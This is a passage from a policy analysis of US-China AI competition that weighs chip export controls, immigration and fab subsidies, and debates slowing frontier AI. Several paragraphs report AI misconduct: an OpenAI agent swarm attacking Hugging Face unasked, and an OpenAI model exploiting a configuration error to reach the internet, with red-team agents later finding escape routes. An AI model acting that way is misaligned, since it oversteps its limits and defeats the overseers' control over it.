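| Change in the odds of an American lead, in percentage points | End of 2028 | End of 2032 | End of 2040 |
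|---|---|---|---|
| *Odds if the rules stay the same* | *92%* | *80%* | *71%* |
| Looser chip rules | −4 to −12 | −2 to −5 | −1 to −2 |
| Tighter chip rules | +3 to +5 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Looser equipment and memory controls | −1 to −2 | −6 to −11 | −3 to +3 |
| Tighter equipment and memory controls | 0 to +1 | +4 to +8 | −3 to +3 |
| More open immigration rules | 0 | +1 to +2 | +2 to +5 |
| Tighter immigration rules | 0 | −1 to −3 | −3 to −8 |
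| New fab subsidies | 0 | 0 | 0 to +1 |

These figures are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. They leave out third countries, so any drop in the United States' odds raises China's by the same amount. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about each policy's effect, and errors in the model itself could be larger.

If the three dates are equally likely, tighter chip rules raise the United States' odds by 2 to 3 points on average, tighter equipment controls by 0 to 4, more open immigration by 1 to 2, and new fab subsidies by less than half a point. Looser chip rules lower them by 2 to 6 points. The United States therefore has more to lose from selling chips freely than to gain from further restrictions, because it is already ahead and each additional month of lead adds less to its odds.

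The November rule on rented chips makes further restrictions look even less valuable. If BIS enforces it well, the ratio under today's rules may already be near 11 and the odds for 2028 near 95%. Raising the ratio from 11 to 14 would then raise the odds by only about 2 points, while loosening the rules could lower them by 7 to 15.

The estimates of zero effect from immigration policy in 2028 are based on the assumption that the labs keep their present staff. A sudden expulsion of foreign researchers would be much more harmful than a change in student visas.

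### Which assumptions change the order?

Changing σ, the uncertainty about the lead, makes every policy's effect on a given date larger or smaller but barely changes their order. It does affect whether to prepare for transformative AI to arrive early or late. If σ were half as large at each date, the United States would be almost certain to lead in 2028 and tighter chip rules would add only about 0.2 percentage points to its odds, while more open immigration would still add 2 to 5 by 2040. If σ were twice as large, tighter chip rules would add 4 to 6 points in 2028 and more open immigration only 1 to 3 in 2040. Some events that could change the lead have little to do with any of these policies. For instance, more than 65% of respondents to Brandt and Segal's Council on Foreign Relations survey said a major open-source model would spread frontier AI more widely.

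Equipment controls have the largest effect in 2032 only because China would by then make at least half its own computing power. If it made a quarter, looser chip rules would lower the American odds by 3 to 8 points and looser equipment controls would lower them by about 3. Faster growth in China's total compute would change the odds more than any policy in the table. If that total grew fivefold a year while America's grew fourfold, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 8 to about 2 by the end of 2032, and the American odds would fall to about 57%. City Journal, an American policy magazine, made a related argument when it criticised the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It said that companies have yet to build most of the computing capacity they will use in the 2030s, so today's ratio may not last.

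The American lead also depends on whether AI speeds up research in both countries. If every American lab progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, while Chinese labs stayed at the old pace, the lead would grow by about 11 months in a single year. That is several times the effect of any policy in the table. If Chinese labs sped up equally, doubling the compute ratio would add 1.8 months to the lead instead of 3.3, though labs would make more progress in each month.

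Chinese labs can't distil the models behind Anthropic's acceleration, because Anthropic has not released them, but they might steal them. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and maybe the model itself. If they are right about both the date and the theft, better security at American labs would shift the odds more than any policy in the table.

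The large effect of immigration in 2040 is based on the assumption that half of the country's advantage in algorithms never reaches its rivals. That share may be too high for a period of 14 years. If every idea leaked within two years, more open immigration would raise the country's odds by only 1 to 2 points by 2040, and tighter immigration would lower them by 1 to 3. Immigration policy would then matter about as much as chip rules in 2040.

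Fab subsidies seem unimportant in a blockade of a year or two, because American data centres could keep using the chips they already have. If a blockade lasted until most of those chips had worn out, a new round of subsidies could raise the American odds by about 7 percentage points. But a blockade that long is unlikely, so the average gain across all cases would be at most 1 or 2 points.

### How do the policies affect each other?

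Export controls limit how much compute China gets, but the American lead also depends on how much fabs outside China produce. If Nvidia's output doubles between 2028 and 2032 and tighter controls hold China to about 7.5 million H100-equivalents a year, American buyers will add about 21 times as much new computing power as China. If Nvidia's output doesn't grow after 2028, they will add only about 10 times as much. The value of equipment controls depends partly on new fabs, even though a subsidy for a single fab does little by itself.

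Electricity can limit the benefit in the same way, because chips kept out of China add little to the American lead until they have a grid connection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones about 140.

Researchers are worth more when they have chips to test their ideas on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

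speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute).

Algorithms improve about 5% faster with 10% more researchers and the same chips, or 10% faster if chips also increase by 10%. Cotra uses the model to work out what METR's finding implies. AI progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. With no increase in computing power for experiments, that takes four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the figure is now nearer ten, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain in productivity.

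If AI can effectively increase a country's research staff tenfold, which no visa policy could do, immigration would matter less than the table shows for 2032, and chip controls would slow China's research as well as its training runs. Until that happens, immigration policy and chip controls support each other, since the controls also limit what a returning researcher can do in China.

An export control that helps the US in 2028 could hurt it by 2040 if Chinese toolmakers improve quickly while the control is in place. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that controls have so far made China a marginal producer of AI chips. That is good evidence about the first few years but weak evidence about what happens after 15, so the table gives the same range for looser and tighter controls in 2040.

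### How easily can a government reverse them?

The figures in the table assume that a policy stays in place until transformative AI arrives. American chip rules have rarely lasted that long. The ban on the H20, for example, lasted about three months.

A guess based on the changes since 2022 is that a chip rule has a one in four chance of reversal each year. At that rate, it has a 56% chance of lasting until the end of 2028 and an 18% chance of lasting until the end of 2032. The November rule may be especially fragile. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its drafting, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. The restriction on EUV machines has been much more stable than the chip rules, so equipment controls are a better choice for someone who expects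 transformative AI in the 2030s.

A policy's effects can outlast it, because lithography machines, settled researchers and finished fabs tend to stay where they are. An administration that refuses a chip sale today can allow it next month, but it can't take back a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre. A mistaken sale is therefore usually harder to correct than a mistaken refusal, unless the refusal permanently drives customers to Chinese suppliers, as opponents of the controls fear.

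### How do others rank these policies?

Nobody seems to have published estimates of all three policies on one scale, but several organisations have stated their priorities. Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes in controls on chips and chipmaking machines, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, but its list includes neither immigration nor fab subsidies. These priorities fit the table for 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI, except that tighter equipment controls would have little effect by then.

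*Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, ranks the policies in nearly the opposite order. It accepts that restrictions may gain time but prioritizes keeping foreign talent, expanding education and building research infrastructure. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* also treats America's appeal to Chinese researchers as a key advantage. Both arguments are much stronger if transformative AI is more than ten years away, so part of their disagreement with Anthropic may be about when it will arrive.

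*Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but calls losing the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". That would be right if lost sales slowed American companies more than lost chips slowed China, but this is unlikely for AI chips during the current shortage.

Other writers don't think a country has to choose between these policies. Brookings' *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024) assesses controls and subsidies together because the Biden administration designed the controls to hold China back and the subsidies to build up American capacity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argues that controls have given the United States time, which it should use to spread its chips and models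 around the world.

The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) rejects the idea of an AI race with a finish line and, like Chan, puts adoption ahead of being first. On that view, a policy that adds five percentage points to a country's odds of building the best model may be worth less than one that helps ordinary companies adopt a slightly older model.

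## Would these policies bring transformative AI sooner or later?

Fab subsidies, immigration rules and export controls would each probably move the arrival of transformative AI by less than a month. Their indirect effect could be larger, because a country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead. But trying to lengthen the lead may make both it and its rival hurry.

### Direct effects on the date

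The country that is ahead sets the date, so a policy changes it mainly through that country's chips and researchers. Suppose transformative AI arrives when the leader's effective compute reaches a certain level. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a policy that raises it by a fraction y brings the date forward by

12 × ln(1 + y) / ln(12) months.

The table applies this to the earlier estimates of each policy's effect on American chips and researchers. Like those estimates, the results are illustrative.

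| Policy | Change in the arrival date |
|---|---|
| New fab subsidies | Up to 2 weeks sooner, and only from about 2032 |
| More open American immigration rules, after five years | 4 to 20 days sooner |
| Tighter American immigration rules, after five years | 8 to 28 days later |
| Tighter chip rules | Up to a week sooner |
| Looser chip rules | 1 to 2 weeks later |

The figure for subsidies assumes that they give the United States 10% more AI chips. A blockade of Taiwan would affect timing far more. If it slowed the growth of effective compute to about 3.3-fold a year, each year of blockade would delay transformative AI by about six months. In 2028 the subsidised plants would shorten that delay by only about eight days.

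Tighter immigration rules slow the leading labs, but some of the researchers those labs lose keep working on AI elsewhere. In Cotra's model, where labour and compute matter equally, an extra researcher contributes about three times as much in the United States as in China, because American researchers have about nine times as much compute each. If half of what a researcher discovers in China reaches American labs, those labs recover only about a sixth of what they lost when the researcher moved.

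The migration studies give some reason for caution about that threefold difference, because a returning researcher's loss varies by field. They also suggest that newcomers can take years to have their full effect, so immigration could shift a 2030s arrival date for transformative AI by more than the table shows.

Chip rules can speed up the leader because chips are scarce, and those China can't use may go to American companies. China may rent nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents abroad. If American companies rented them instead, their compute would rise by about 4%, which would speed them up by six days. The figures for looser rules assume that every chip sold to China would otherwise have gone to an American company.

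A shortage of compute in China might also produce cheaper methods that everyone can copy, as it probably did at DeepSeek. But ChinaTalk cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that labs short of compute have no particular reason to find better algorithms faster. The net effect on the leader is probably small.

Equipment controls barely affect when transformative AI arrives as long as the United States is ahead, because they mostly reduce the number of chips that only Chinese companies would use. They could delay AI's economic effects inside China, where companies would have less compute for running models.

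### Does a lead give the leader time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

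He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, so "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without losing the American lead. He accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow on their own (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he also wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and curbs on distillation. On this view, export controls that bring transformative AI a few days closer could also let the United States delay it by months.

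In its *2028* paper, Anthropic expects that if Chinese models were level with American ones, competitive pressure would lead companies to test models less before release and make governments hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks talks with China are most productive when the American lead is large.

A year's delay, however, is long compared with the present lead. If American labs slowed down only by using less compute, halving it would delay them by 3.3 months, and a full year's delay would require cutting it to a twelfth. If China kept its present pace, a national compute ratio of 8 would leave China about two months ahead after that delay. With the ratio of 16 that the Institute for Progress estimates for the leading labs, the United States would keep a lead of about six weeks. Tighter chip rules add only 1.5 to 2.7 months to the lead, so they can't offset a year's delay by themselves.

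### Would China slow down too?

ChinaTalk argues that it would, at least partly. It says Chinese labs save effort by following closely behind American ones, which it calls "drafting". Chinese labs can distill American models, adopt methods that American labs have already tested, and buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

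If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects longer testing before release to preserve the true gap between them. It expects limits on American compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is plausible, but the estimate of how much Chinese labs gain rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with training small models on R1's outputs. There is also a risk of counting the same benefit twice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that continues, the American lead should grow, but Chinese labs would also depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold, because resellers still offer access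 to Claude and developers can still see what the model does when it edits and tests code.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow its research and still keep up with China because its main advantage is compute. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research 1.9 times faster if their models were equally good. An American lab could therefore match the Chinese pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

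Parrack's figure of 3.5 gives a lead of only 6 months by the formula used earlier, and halving the American lab's compute would reduce that to under 3. He also argues that slowing down may lose no time overall, because accidents cause delays too. He says failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI caused delays of weeks to months. A steadier pace would also give labs time to protect their models from theft.

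### Does seeking a lead feed a race?

Critics of this strategy doubt that a country with a lead would use the extra time to work on safety. They also think that trying to get ahead makes the rival try harder.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a US government project that would race to build advanced AI and then control its development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high, and only the risk of misuse as low. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, keep its own systems under control and turn better AI into lasting power over other countries. They also describe a world in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. These threats would delay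 transformative AI but could escalate.

These ratings are judgements by people who already favour a halt, and a national project goes much further than the three policies considered here. But a rival can feel threatened without one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The question matters because China could retaliate before that advantage was complete.

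China has retaliated against US export controls before. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved the measures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. An analyst told CNA that the MATCH Act would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Such retaliation could delay transformative AI by holding up data centres and new fabs, even if it made Chinese leaders more determined to build their own chips.

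Proposals to slow down can also provoke suspicion. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI and keep American dominance. That reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei asks China to cooperate under a plan that denies it chips.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies have exaggerated the race to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2024, for example, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said America's stated aim of global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Transformer has no obvious interest in attacking the export controls it criticises,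 since its main funder also supports groups that shaped them.

If Transformer is right that Beijing has not committed to building AGI, the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei assumes. That would weaken the case for racing, but it wouldn't show that export controls cause a race.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) objects that a lead disappears too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed. He cites a fall in the performance gap from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But such percentages understate the gap, which has persisted since 2023 when measured in months. His point would also apply to Amodei's plan, because a lead that disappears within months leaves no time for a long slowdown.

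The two sides agree on more than they sometimes admit. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he still thinks a leading company is best placed to get others to copy its safety practices.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company moved training offline and had its own agents try to break out, and that the agents found new ways to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed,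 says developers should have to document the safety of a frontier run before continuing it.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a better one, and it wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

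Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the delay. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it sold shares to the public, and it kept releasing products. The writer still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

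These pauses show that companies in the leading country will sometimes give up time for safety, but not that the lead over China made this possible. An accident prompted OpenAI's pause, and the lead that Anthropic risked was mostly over other American companies. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. Nobody knows what either company would have done if Chinese models had matched theirs.

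Both pauses were also short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's six-week pause would delay transformative AI by at most six weeks, and only if no other company built it first. Even so, six weeks is longer than any change in the table.

### A claimed lead and no brakes

President Trump's position counts against the argument that a large lead makes governments cautious. In September he claimed a lead of at least a year, more than the tests support, and in the same remarks said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He presented the lead as a reason to keep going. Other governments might behave differently, but his position shows that a government can believe it has a large lead and still refuse to slow down.

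Confidence may have made Trump more willing to talk to China. Chan said it gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

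The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, two days after China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that day despite the threat. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

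Tighter chip rules don't automatically end talks about AI. They may still make an agreement harder to reach, but nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the rule. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, saying before the trip that he didn't want to "insult China", which suggests that diplomacy was also holding back the controls. One analyst told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely, but she blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

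Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI, so their dialogue has not yet changed when transformative AI will arrive. The Institute for Progress wants them to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. Chan considers anything like an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
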